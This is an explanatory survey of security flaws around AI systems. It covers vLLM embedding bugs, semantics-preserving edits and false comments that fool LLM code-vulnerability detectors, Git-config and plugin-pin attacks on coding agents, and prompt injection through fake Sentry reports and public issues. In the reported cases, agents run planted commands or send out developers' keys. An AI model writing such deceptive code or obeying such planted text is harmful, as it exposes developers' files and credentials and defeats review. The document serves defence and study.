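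vLLM didn't check. It relied on PyTorch, a software library that can verify the positions but stopped doing so by default in version 2.8.0. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-62164*, published in November 2025, a malformed embedding could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. A guardrail that reads text would have had nothing to inspect. (Attacks on coding agents can also lead to code running on a victim's machine, but there the model issues the commands.)

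### Three attempts at a repair

Version 0.11.1 turned prompt embeddings off by default but didn't add the missing check. An OSV advisory from January 2026, *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj*, called this "not sufficient" because attackers could still crash servers that had the feature turned on. A later record in the national database, *CVE-2026-56340*, lists versions before 0.13.0 as affected.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes a flaw in the check itself: in some later versions, its on/off setting applied to the whole server process. When vLLM loaded several embeddings at once, finishing one could switch the check off while another was still loading. Version 0.26.0 fixed this in August 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, affecting only the server's availability.

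Servers need to check the sizes of embeddings as well as positions. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) describes a related flaw in which an embedding of the wrong size crashed vLLM, even when the model wasn't meant to accept embeddings.

The safest repair is to accept fewer kinds of input. Operators who don't need embeddings can leave the feature off without affecting customers who send text. Operators who need them can require a fixed size and number type, and reject the sparse format. Embeddings usually contain few zeros, so most honest callers would lose little without the sparse format, but programs that already use it would have to change.

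## Code altered to mislead AI code reviewers

The flaw in vLLM was a missing check on positions in a list. Software teams increasingly use language models to find mistakes like this before they accept new code. A contributor can try to get a flaw past the model by changing only the text around it. The attack succeeds if the model wrongly concludes that the code has no vulnerability.

### Edits that change the verdict but not the program

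Let P(x) stand for what a program P does with the input x, and let D be a detector that labels programs as vulnerable or safe. An edit T evades the detector if

T(P)(x) = P(x) for every input x

D(P) = vulnerable, but D(T(P)) = safe

A semantics-preserving edit leaves a program's behaviour the same on every input. Any flaw in the original program is therefore still in the edited version, but a detector misled by the edit no longer reports it.

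Such edits exist because source code is written for both machines and people. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) uses a distinction that Casalnuovo and colleagues drew in 2020 between code's formal channel and its natural-language channel. The formal channel determines what the machine executes. The natural-language channel consists of names, comments and documentation, which help people but are ignored by the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions). A language model processes both channels as one sequence of tokens.

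This ten-line program in C stores a day's rainfall by the hour:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int rain[24];
void record(int hour, int mm) {
    rain[hour] = mm;
}
int main(void) {
    int hour, mm;
    scanf("%d %d", &hour, &mm);
    record(hour, mm);
}
```

The list has 24 places, numbered 0 to 23, but the program never checks the hour that the user types. If someone enters 30, the program writes past the end of the list. A condition such as `if (hour >= 0 && hour < 24)` before the write would fix this bug, but all of the following edits leave it in place.

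| Edit | In the example | Why the flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `hour` becomes `valid_hour` throughout | A name doesn't limit a value |
| Comment | "The rain gauge sends only hours 0 to 23." | The compiler skips comments |
| Unused macro | A definition of `HOUR_LIMIT` that no other line uses | The compiler inserts a macro's text only where its name appears |
| Disabled block | A bounds check that is compiled only if `CHECK_HOURS` is defined, which it never is | The compiler discards the block |
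| Unreachable branch | `if (0) { hour = 0; }` | The condition is never true |

The disabled block and the unreachable branch look like working code, so a reader has to notice that they never run.

### Searching for text that flips the verdict

In 2020, Yefet, Alon and Yahav published some of the first adversarial examples for code models, made by renaming identifiers and inserting dead code (Sun, Oprea and Wong, *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, 2026). In February 2026, Sun and colleagues tested all five edits in the table on detectors built from large language models.

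Each edit carried a string of odd-looking characters, s, which a search program had chosen to maximise

J(s) = log P(safe | code with s) − log P(vulnerable | code with s)

J is the logit for "safe" minus the logit for "vulnerable". If the detector gives "vulnerable" a logit of 3 and "safe" a logit of 1, J is −2, and a string that raises J by more than 2 makes "safe" the more likely answer. The researchers maximised the average J over ten vulnerable functions so that one string would work on many programs.

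The search uses gradients to estimate how replacing each token would change J. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, so the researchers ran the search on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and used the finished strings unchanged against six other models. The test set contained 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from real projects. The success rates below count only functions that the detector had flagged before the edit.

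| Detector | Flagged before | Renaming | Comment | Unused macro | Disabled block | Unreachable branch | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0% | 34.7% | 64.5% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 59.8% | 99.7% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 4.7% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 42.6% | 72.1% | 95.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 86.8% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 26.9% | 91.5% | 85.8% | 98.8% | 63.2% | 99.4% |
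| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 31.1% | 65.5% | 42.4% | 71.6% | 19.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 10.6% | 18.3% | 21.6% | 28.1% | 17.6% | 44.0% |

The last column describes an attacker who can try all five edits. StarCoder2-15B resisted four of them almost completely but failed on the fifth, so a test that used only one edit could miss this weakness.

The optimised string succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for random tokens in a comment under the same conditions. An attacker with direct access to a detector's weights can do better still. When the researchers ran the search on CodeAstra, a model trained to find vulnerabilities, only four of the 3,454 functions it had originally flagged were still flagged under all five edits.

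GPT-5-mini was the most resistant model. Using renaming strings from a larger open model raised the success rate of renaming only from 10.6% to 13.4%, so the weakness of the original search model doesn't seem to explain GPT-5-mini's resistance. But the researchers couldn't run the search on GPT-5-mini directly, so 44% is a lower limit on its vulnerability. GPT-5-mini also flagged 54% of harmless functions as vulnerable, and a detector with this bias may be harder to mislead into labelling vulnerable code safe. This can't be the whole explanation, because CodeAstra flagged 70% of harmless functions and was still misled.

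Sun and colleagues confirmed that the edited code still parsed, and they compiled a subset of 1,434 functions. Renaming broke 9.1% of these, which they counted as failed attacks. They didn't run the programs, so the claim that the edits preserve behaviour depends on how they constructed them. The strings also look strange, so a style checker or a human reviewer might reject them.

### Plausible but false comments

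Wu and Nita-Rotaru used comments rather than strange strings, and had an AI attacker write them to sound like a developer's. The attacker, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, first wrote new functions based on real flaws that developers had fixed. Each function contained a null-pointer dereference, an attempt to use a memory address that may be empty, which typically crashes the program. The researchers kept 125 functions that compiled, passed any tests the project had, and contained a real flaw according to an AI judge.

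The attacker then read the detector's explanation of what was wrong, identified the assumption behind it and wrote a comment contradicting that assumption. In the rainfall program, the detector might report that nothing limits `hour`. The attacker would then add a comment claiming that the rain gauge's software rejects any hour above 23. The detector can't check this claim because it is given only these ten lines.

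The attacker phrased its claim in ten styles, including a short note, a step-by-step security analysis and a fake report from a testing tool. If all ten failed, it revised them for up to five rounds using the detector's latest explanations. The table compares this attack with a single fixed comment stating that the pointer is not null, and with two defences.

| Detector | Underlying model | Fixed comment | Adaptive comments | Adaptive, detector told to distrust comments | Adaptive, separate analysis without comments first |
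|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 97.4% | 93.9% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o mini | 2.6% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 17.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.2% |

Adaptive comments succeeded more often than fixed ones partly because the adaptive attacker could submit up to 60 comments per function. With only one attempt, a fixed comment succeeded about 9% of the time and the adaptive attacker's first short note about 32%, averaged over the four detectors. Tailoring the claim to the detector's explanation therefore helps considerably even without repeated tries.

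Security analyses were the most persuasive style, with a success rate of 81.1% after revision, and invented test results were the least persuasive, at 46.4%. One detector's output included the objection that passing tests might not cover every situation. The same method had success rates of 73% to 100% on a second type of flaw, in which a program uses memory after releasing it.

VulTrial was the easiest to deceive even though it has several copies of GPT-4o debate each finding. The copy assigned to defend the code cited the false comments. In Vul-RAG, which looks up similar past vulnerabilities before it decides, half of the successful comments worked by changing which cases it retrieved.

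Wu and Nita-Rotaru didn't test whether a comment written for one detector also works on another. Their attacker had unlimited access to a local copy of the detector and could read its explanations. About 30 queries per function were enough for a success rate of around 90% or higher on every detector. A modest query limit might therefore not help much, but hiding the explanations might.

### Whether newer models resist

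None of these four detectors uses a model stronger than GPT-4o. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 short programs that each contained one flaw. False comments, such as a claim that a security team had approved the code, changed detection rates by −5 to +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. The three open models detected far fewer flaws even without the false comments, but they were no easier to deceive. The comments were fixed in advance, and fixed comments also had a low success rate in *ALIBI*.

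Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports less uniform results from 18,400 calls to seven models. The company tested 100 malicious or abusive scripts containing notices to AI readers that the code was harmless. The effect depended on the class of model and the share of the file made up of comments. As few as 20 comments could deceive the most vulnerable model, which was one of the cheaper ones.

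*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about adaptive comments and newer models. The researchers submitted 159 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that reintroduced known vulnerabilities, and gave each attack up to five rounds of review. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each approved only two of the 159 when the attack used comments in the style of *ALIBI*.

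The two models are much stronger than GPT-4o, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models, because the test also differed. These reviewers could run the code and reject it for any defect, while the detectors in *ALIBI* judged its text. The attacker also had fewer attempts.

Newer models aren't always more robust to edited code. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on predicting a program's output. Changes to the programs and their inputs generally lowered accuracy a little, but lowered GPT-5.2's substantially. Specialised training can also introduce a hidden weakness. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Llama with Foundation-Sec, a model fine-tuned for security work. Foundation-Sec was better at classifying ordinary scripts, but missed some malicious ones after harmless-looking rewrites, such as replacing a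 command with its shorter alias. Llama missed none of the rewritten scripts.

### Repairing only what the reviewer noticed

Gong and colleagues had much more success when the attacker could change the code's behaviour. Their attack keeps only the vulnerability and otherwise makes whatever repairs the reviewer asks for, so it isn't a semantics-preserving edit.

Suppose a reviewer rejects the rainfall program because hour 30 would write past the end of the list. The attacker adds `if (hour < 24)` and resubmits. The reviewer confirms that hour 30 is now harmless and approves the change, but hour −1 still writes to memory before the start of the list. In one real case, a reviewer requested a directory check in a file server. The attacker added it, but the server could still expose files outside the directory through symbolic links, a kind of shortcut between folders.

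This approach succeeded on 33 of the 159 changes with Sonnet 5 and 25 with GPT-5.5. An attacker who could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer succeeded on 70 with Sonnet 5. The reviewer's explanations, which honest contributors also need, helped the attacker. When the attacker learned only whether the change had passed, successes fell from 33 to 19.

Bernstein, Beste and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which models recognise a familiar programming pattern and overlook a small error in it. For example, the check `hour <= 24` looks almost exactly like a correct one but lets the program write to a 25th place that doesn't exist.

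### A model that ignores ordinary rewriting

The smallest effect of rewriting in these studies comes from UniXcoder, a model with only 125 million parameters. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, trained several models to detect vulnerabilities and then tested them on functions rewritten in four ways:

- swapping the sides of a comparison, so that `hour < 24` becomes `24 > hour`
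- reversing a condition and exchanging the two branches that depend on it
- splitting a compound condition into separate ones
- converting between two kinds of loop

Across the models tested, reversing conditions lowered performance by 15.8% on average, and splitting conditions lowered it by 1.3%. UniXcoder's performance fell by 0.1% on average. The researchers suggest that it benefited from its original training, which taught it to represent altered versions of the same code similarly internally.

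However, the rewrites followed fixed rules, and nobody searched for the ones most likely to deceive the model. An average can also stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions, and an attacker needs only one favourable change. UniXcoder's stable results don't show that it detects flaws well. On a realistic test set in which only 3% of functions were vulnerable, it found 78% of the flaws, but fewer than 8% of its warnings were correct.

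### Cutting the code down to what matters

Another way to resist misleading text is to remove everything that can't affect the suspected flaw before the detector reads the code. This is called program slicing. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, combine it with two fine-tuned language models. On the rainfall program, their method would work roughly as follows:

1. Joern, a tool that analyses code without running it, turns the program into a graph. The graph records how statements are nested, the order in which they can run, and which values and conditions affect which others.
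2. The first model reads the code and writes a query that searches the graph for a dangerous path. Here the path runs from `scanf`, which reads the hour, to the line that writes to `rain[hour]`.
3. Another query finds the variables that appear on the same lines as the path, such as `rain` and `mm`.
4. Joern works backwards from the path and these variables, and keeps the code that can affect them. This includes the line that gives `rain` 24 places.
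5. The second model reads only the resulting slice and decides whether it is vulnerable.

Comments and unused macros never reach the second model because they don't affect any value on the path. An unreachable branch that sets `hour` to 0 might reach it, because the graph may record the branch as a possible source of `hour`'s value. In the researchers' tests, slices were 68% to 91% shorter than the original code.

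Removing comments did not change the results because the slices contained none. Other edits changed the share of vulnerable functions detected.

| Test set | Original slices | Parameters renamed | Code added that never runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI (programs written by AI) | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| PrimeVul (real projects) | 45.0% | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| SVEN (real projects) | 95.3% | 69.8% | 62.8% |

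The PrimeVul set had only 40 vulnerable functions, so the changes measured on it are less certain than those on SVEN. The researchers describe applying the edits to the finished slices, so the table shows how well the second model handles altered code, but not how much of the added code the slicing step would have removed.

With slicing, the detector can't find a flaw that the slice leaves out. Three security experts examined 25 wrong verdicts. In 40% of them, the query had searched for the wrong type of flaw, and in another 32% it had missed essential context. The model that writes the queries also reads the original code, so a misleading name or comment might cause it to write the wrong query. Lekssays and colleagues didn't test this.

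### What a detector loses with the text

Deleting comments and preprocessor lines (macros and conditionally compiled blocks) is simpler than slicing. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, it stopped three of the five edits completely but had no effect on renaming or unreachable branches.

Removing comments also removes useful information. A detector that is given only the function `record` would benefit from a true comment that `hour` comes straight from the keyboard. Thornton found that removing comments made weaker models miss more flaws. But in tests by Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 8.6% more vulnerable functions without comments, so the effect depends on the model and the code.

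A more selective defence in *ALIBI* has a separate model delete only the comments it can't verify from the code. Fewer than 3% of the attacker's comments got past this filter, but the attacker had written them to deceive the detectors and had no chance to adapt to the filter. The filter would also tend to remove true comments about other files, because it can't verify those either.

Replacing names with neutral labels has a similar drawback. Changing `hour` to `VAR0`, for example, removes a clue that the value should lie between 0 and 23. When Li and colleagues replaced all names and text strings this way, models raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities, and their balanced accuracy fell by only 1% on average.

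Text outside the code can also mislead a reviewer. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) examines cues such as the author's reputation. A model may be less likely to report a flaw in code credited to a long-time contributor, and may be more likely to report one if the code is credited to a newcomer. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that misleading pull-request descriptions caused reviewers to miss known vulnerabilities, and that removing the descriptions let them detect all the relevant ones they had missed. A reviewer needs the description to judge whether the code does what its author intended, so it may be better to hide the text only during the security check.

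Training a model on altered code keeps all the text, but can make the model more vulnerable to some edits. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of all five edits and then searched for new strings. The success rate of attacks using comments fell from 42.0% to 0.2%, and that of attacks using disabled blocks fell from 99.0% to zero, but that of attacks using renaming rose from 43.5% to 89.6%. The share of detected flaws that the model still caught under every edit rose only from 0.13% to 3.88%.

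### Checking what the code does

Static analysis examines a program's possible behaviour without running it. For the rainfall program, an analyser could detect that `hour` may be any whole number while `rain` has only 24 places, regardless of the comments. Thornton gave models the findings of such tools as hints to verify, which raised detection to 96.9% and recovered 47% of the flaws the models had missed. This was a favourable test, because Thornton had already confirmed that the tools could detect every flaw in the set.

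A model may not notice when a tool is wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models true and false notes about the same operations in C and C++ functions. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because models looked for the check and found it. Telling models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Using a separate call to check each note against the code first raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant.

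Gong and colleagues compared several kinds of review on the 33 attacks that had deceived Sonnet 5.

| Review method | Attacks caught, out of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions, with the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis | 20 | $50 |
| Recheck the whole change in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Check whether the underlying cause is gone | 23 | $52 |
| Run a known exploit for the flaw | 29 | $73 |

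The original review cost $12 and by definition caught none of these attacks. The researchers didn't repeat it, so some of the other methods' catches may reflect chance variation between reviews. None of the methods rejected any of the 33 genuine repairs, but a busy project would also need to know how they handle ordinary changes.

Running an exploit worked best, but it missed four attacks, for reasons that included untested paths and a missing build tool. A reviewer also doesn't normally have an exploit for a flaw that nobody has reported yet. A reviewer that runs submitted code needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach, because the contributor may have written the code to attack the reviewer's machine.

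## Code that makes agents and applications run an attacker's commands

A coding agent can run an attacker's commands before anyone asks it to read or test the code. Agents normally have the permissions of the developer who starts them, so these commands can often reach the developer's files, passwords and accounts. An attacker can get an agent to run commands in three ways, and a different component fails in each.

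| Route | What fails | Harmless example | Does the model take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project configuration | The ordinary software around the model | A settings file names a program that opens a calculator, and the agent's software starts it | No |
| Planted text | The model, which treats data as instructions | A fake error report recommends a command that opens a calculator | Yes, it has to follow the text |
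| Model output | The application, which trusts what the model wrote | A travel site runs a database query exactly as the model wrote it | Yes, it has to write the query |

Training a model to resist manipulation can reduce the danger from planted text and unsafe output, but it can't stop a command that runs before the model receives any input.

### Git settings that start a program

Most developers use Git to record the versions of their code. Each project has a hidden folder, `.git`, which holds these records and a local settings file. One setting, `core.fsmonitor`, specifies a helper program that identifies changed files, which makes Git faster on large projects. Git starts the helper during routine operations such as `git status`, which lists what has changed. Whoever writes the settings file can therefore choose a program for Git to run.

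Coding agents run `git status` and similar commands in the background to find out where they are. In September 2026 the security firm Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven agents that ran these commands without switching off the project's own settings. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes the findings. In a harmless version, a freelancer sends the travel site's developer a weather widget as a zip file:

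1. The file includes a `.git` folder, whose settings name a program that opens a calculator.
2. The developer unpacks the file and starts a coding agent in the folder.
3. The agent's software runs Git to look up the current branch and the changed files.
4. Git starts the named program with the developer's permissions, and the calculator opens.

The attack works only if the victim receives a copy of the folder itself, in an archive or on a shared drive or USB stick, because `git clone`, the usual way to download a project, doesn't copy the local settings (Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*). This makes the attack much harder to spread.

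The agents differed in how early the command ran.

| Agent | When the command ran | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Fixed by version 2.1.196 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Not fixed |
| Qwen Code | Before the user had signed in | Not fixed |
| Grok Build | On the first keystroke | Not fixed |
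| goose | When the user started a code review | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex CLI | While it collected information about the project | Fixed in 0.131.0 |

Cursor had also shipped a fix, but a second flaw in Claude Code, in its `ultrareview` command, was still open.

The goose case is the clearest evidence that even a model that never follows malicious instructions would not stop these attacks. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), goose runs the command before it contacts a model, with no prompt from the user and no request for approval. In Codex, the helper ran outside the sandbox because OpenAI had built the sandbox around commands that the model chooses, and this command came from Codex's own software.

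Manifold is a security company, but others have confirmed much of what it found. GitHub published the goose advisory, and OpenAI published three records for Codex that credit three unrelated research groups. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) notes that five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates, which suggests the flaw was fairly easy to find.

There is less evidence that criminals have used it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) rates the severity of the main Codex flaw at 7.3 out of 10 and estimates the chance of exploitation at below 1%. The flaw is not on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, but that list is incomplete because a flaw is added only after someone notices and reports an attack.

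### Fixes that covered one command at a time

Two popular code editors had the same problem years earlier. According to Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Microsoft fixed it in Visual Studio Code 1.63.1 and JetBrains fixed it in the 2021.3.1 versions of its editors. Nizry, who works for Sonar, a seller of code-analysis tools, found the flaw again in Claude Code.

Anthropic first tried to fix this in version 2.0.34, in November 2025. Claude Code stopped running `git status` before the user had accepted the trust prompt, but it still ran five other Git commands. Nizry looked for a setting that one of them would act on. Several candidates failed. One, for example, controls an interactive viewer, which Claude Code never opened because it captured Git's output. Nizry then found that `git log` would start whatever program the settings named for checking digital signatures.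 Claude Code's own project settings could also run commands before the prompt. Anthropic had fixed these problems by version 2.0.71, in December.

In June 2026, version 2.1.193 had the original start-up behaviour again. The Hacker News doesn't explain how it returned, but a later change to the start-up sequence could easily undo a fix that depends on the order of steps.

Each of these repairs removed one command or one setting, and Git has many of both. Grith, another security vendor, tried the attack on Git 2.43.0 in three configurations. The hostile program ran on standard Git and also with a widely cited protection from 2022 turned on, because that protection covers a different way of delivering the settings. It didn't run when Grith blanked the `core.fsmonitor` setting for the command, which Claude Code now does on every call. Blanking settings by name works only for the names a developer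 has thought of, as the signature program shows. It is safer to run no Git command in an untrusted folder, or to run Git inside a sandbox from the start.

Some attacks replace Git itself. When a project loaded, Cursor looked for the Git program in several places, including the project folder, so an attacker could supply a different program under Git's name. The security firm Mindgard reported this in December 2025 and published the details seven months later, when The Hacker News (2026) found that Cursor had issued neither a patch nor an advisory. The attack doesn't use Git settings, so blanking them wouldn't help.

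### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

Claude Code and Codex ask whether the user trusts a new folder. If they ran nothing until the user answered, none of the attacks described so far could start before then. But many users will say yes, because they opened the folder to work on it.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines what can run between that answer and the user's first message. A project can define a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. When the server is a program on the developer's machine, Codex starts it as soon as the user trusts the project, even if the model never needs the tool. In Claude Code, the project's settings could change the list of folders the agent searches for programs, so that it found the project's version of Git before the real one. Neither method needed a reply from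 the model or further approval from the user.

Codex has a second check for hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in a session. It fingerprints each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. The fingerprint doesn't cover the scripts that the definition refers to, so an attacker could change a script without changing the approved definition.

Criminals already use this route. In a campaign described by Microsoft and cited by Datadog, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust a project, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task that the project defined. In another case, three malicious software packages installed hooks in Claude Code that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

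Vendors and researchers disagree about whether this counts as a flaw. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a similar attack on four agents. Anthropic declined the report, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration. That rule is consistent, and some rule like it is necessary because developers want their project settings to work. But people can't give informed consent to files they haven't read, and even a careful reader is exposed after missing just one place where the project names a program to run.

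Datadog recommends treating the trust prompt as a request to run the project's set-up script and opening unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment that holds no passwords. Datadog and Adversa AI both sell security products for AI systems, but following this advice doesn't require buying one.

### A pinned plugin that no one compared with its pin

A plugin adds tools or instructions to an agent. Agents find plugins through marketplaces, which list where to download each one. A plugin's owner could make it malicious after it has been reviewed by changing the code, so a marketplace can pin the plugin to one version using a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies a saved version of the code. GitHub's documentation for Copilot described a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the plugin's branches.

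AIR's *Plugin4Shell* shows how four agents could install code other than the pinned version. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version from Git but never checked which version they had received. A branch is a named line of development, and Git accepts almost any name for one, including one that looks like a commit hash. When the same string fits both a branch and a saved version, Git picks the branch. A plugin's owner could use this to deliver different code, which the agent would install while reporting the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of this flaw that involved a different name.

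The repair is a single comparison after the download:

hash of the version on disk = pinned hash, or stop

According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), this comparison takes one line of code. The agent has to make it, because only the agent can check what it has downloaded. A marketplace could accept only hosts that reject names that look like hashes, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

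Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with what the vendors had published by late September.

| Agent | Repair | What the vendor published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, June 2026 | Release notes that don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Nothing found |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google had moved consumer users to another product |

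Claude Code's release notes gave users no reason to update quickly. None of the four vendors had published an advisory, and the flaw had no number in the public vulnerability catalogue, so automatic scanners would probably have missed it too.

An attacker needs control of a plugin's repository, where its code is stored. The attacker could be a dishonest author, or could gain control through a stolen account or a repository that has changed hands. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent can install the changed code without any action by the user, but the victim must already have the plugin. AIR earlier reported that repository takeovers had affected 925 agent skills used by 134,000 agents. If those figures are right, an attacker could realistically gain control of a repository.

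AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the 925 skills. The flaw itself is better supported than these claims, since OpenAI's changelog entry describes the missing check, but AIR is the only source for Anthropic's confirmation.

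### Error reports that an agent treats as instructions

Even if the agent's software handles settings and plugins safely, an attacker can still send text to the model. The travel site might use Sentry, a service that collects crash reports. Crashes happen in visitors' browsers, so the site's public code includes a key that lets any browser submit a report. The key doesn't let anyone read reports, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish.

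*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a way to abuse this arrangement that Tenet Security found and named "agentjacking". An attacker copies the key from the site and submits a fake crash report. The report imitates the layout of Sentry's own advice and recommends a command as the solution. Later, the site's developer tells a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches the reports through MCP, finds what looks like Sentry's recommendation, and runs the command with the developer's permissions.

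This is a prompt injection by Willison's criterion, because the agent has combined the developer's trusted request with a stranger's text. It is also reasonable for the agent to act on the report, since the developer asked for a fix and genuine reports contain information about how to make one. In Tenet's tests, telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't stop them from acting on it.

Tenet confirmed that the attack worked against more than 100 real targets, and reports a success rate of 85% across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a false report. These are only possible targets, because an attack also requires a developer who connects an agent to Sentry and asks it to deal with the errors. The 85% combines results for several agents, so it doesn't show whether some models resisted much better than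 others. Tenet specialises in security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its tests were demonstrations by researchers, and Muncaster mentions no criminal use of the method.

Many other sources of text have the same weakness. *Takedown* (2025) describes a case in Cursor where an attacker could plant instructions in a public issue, a post where users report bugs. Without asking for approval, the agent could then read private files, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to servers, and send them out with its own web tools.

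*GitInject* (2026) studies agents that start automatically when someone proposes a change to a project. A contributor can include a configuration file for the agent in the proposed change. If the system copies the contributor's version of the project before it starts the agent, the agent loads the file as the project's own guidance and gives it more weight than a stranger's comment. The agent may then leak the project's secrets or overlook bugs. The paper found that thousands of public projects use the set-ups it studied. Better training would help only a little, because the system wrongly presents the file to the model as coming from the project. A project can avoid the problem by loading the agent's configuration only from its own approved version.

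### How far a more resistant model helps

Consider a model so well trained that it follows a planted instruction once in 1,000 attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a text that fails against a model once is likely to fail again. But Tenet points out that an attacker can send one crafted report to thousands of projects at once and needs only one to work. Lowering the success rate from 85% to 0.1% would be a large improvement, but a developer with valuable passwords would still need a second barrier.

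Two flaws from 2026 show when the second barrier works and when it fails. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* describes a flaw in which Codex follows instructions in a hostile project and runs a Git command that can write files, without asking the user. If the command changes Codex's configuration, an attacker's program can start with the user's full permissions the next time Codex loads that configuration. The sandbox stays on even when Codex skips the approval, though, and on macOS and Linux the default sandbox can stop the attack by blocking writes outside the permitted folders.

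Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607* concerns Claude Code from version 2.1.38 until the fix in 2.1.163. The reliable form of this attack also began with text planted in a project, but it exploited the way Claude Code handled worktrees (extra working copies of a project) to make Git look for its settings in the wrong folder. By combining this with `core.fsmonitor` and misleading file links, the attacker could overwrite files in the user's home folder, including one that runs whenever the user opens a command window. The attacker's code would then run outside the sandbox. A model that refused the planted instructions would have prevented the reliable form of the attack, but other attacks could still have used the Git flaw.

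### Applications that run what the model writes

The travel site might let customers ask questions about its weather records. The model turns "Which cities were above 20 degrees yesterday?" into a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, and the site's program runs the query. A customer might instead get the model to write a query that lists other people's bookings. Researchers call this prompt-to-SQL injection. An application may also run Python written by the model, for example to do a calculation. The same kind of attack can happen there, and Python can also open files and start programs.

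For ordinary SQL injection, developers have a dependable repair in the parameterised query. The developer writes the query in advance and leaves a gap for the value:

```sql
SELECT temperature FROM weather WHERE city = ?
```

The program sends the query and the value "Tokyo" to the database separately, so the value can't change what the query does. If the model supplies SQL instead of a city, the database looks for a city with that name and finds none.

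Parameterised queries have two limits in an application built on a language model. The gaps in a query can hold only values, not table names or new conditions, so developers can't write every query in advance for a site that lets users ask any question. Parameterised queries also don't block a legitimate value that belongs to someone else. If a query looks up bookings by customer number and the model supplies the number, a manipulated model can supply another customer's, so the program should take the number from the customer's login instead.

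When the model has to write whole queries, database permissions can limit what those queries access. The travel site could run them through an account that can read only the weather table, so a query for bookings would fail no matter how the customer got the model to write it. Model-written code likewise needs to run in a sandbox without access to the network or private files.

An application can be unsafe even if it never runs model-written code. CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a critical flaw from August 2026 in version 3.3.0b1 of DSPy, a framework for building programs around language models. When DSPy expected an image or sound file from the model, it accepted an address in the model's answer. If the address pointed to a file on the machine running DSPy, DSPy read the file and included its contents in the next prompt. An attacker who ran the model's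 server would receive that prompt. The model's training makes no difference here, because the attacker controls the model. The program could have accepted only web addresses, or only files that the user had already supplied.

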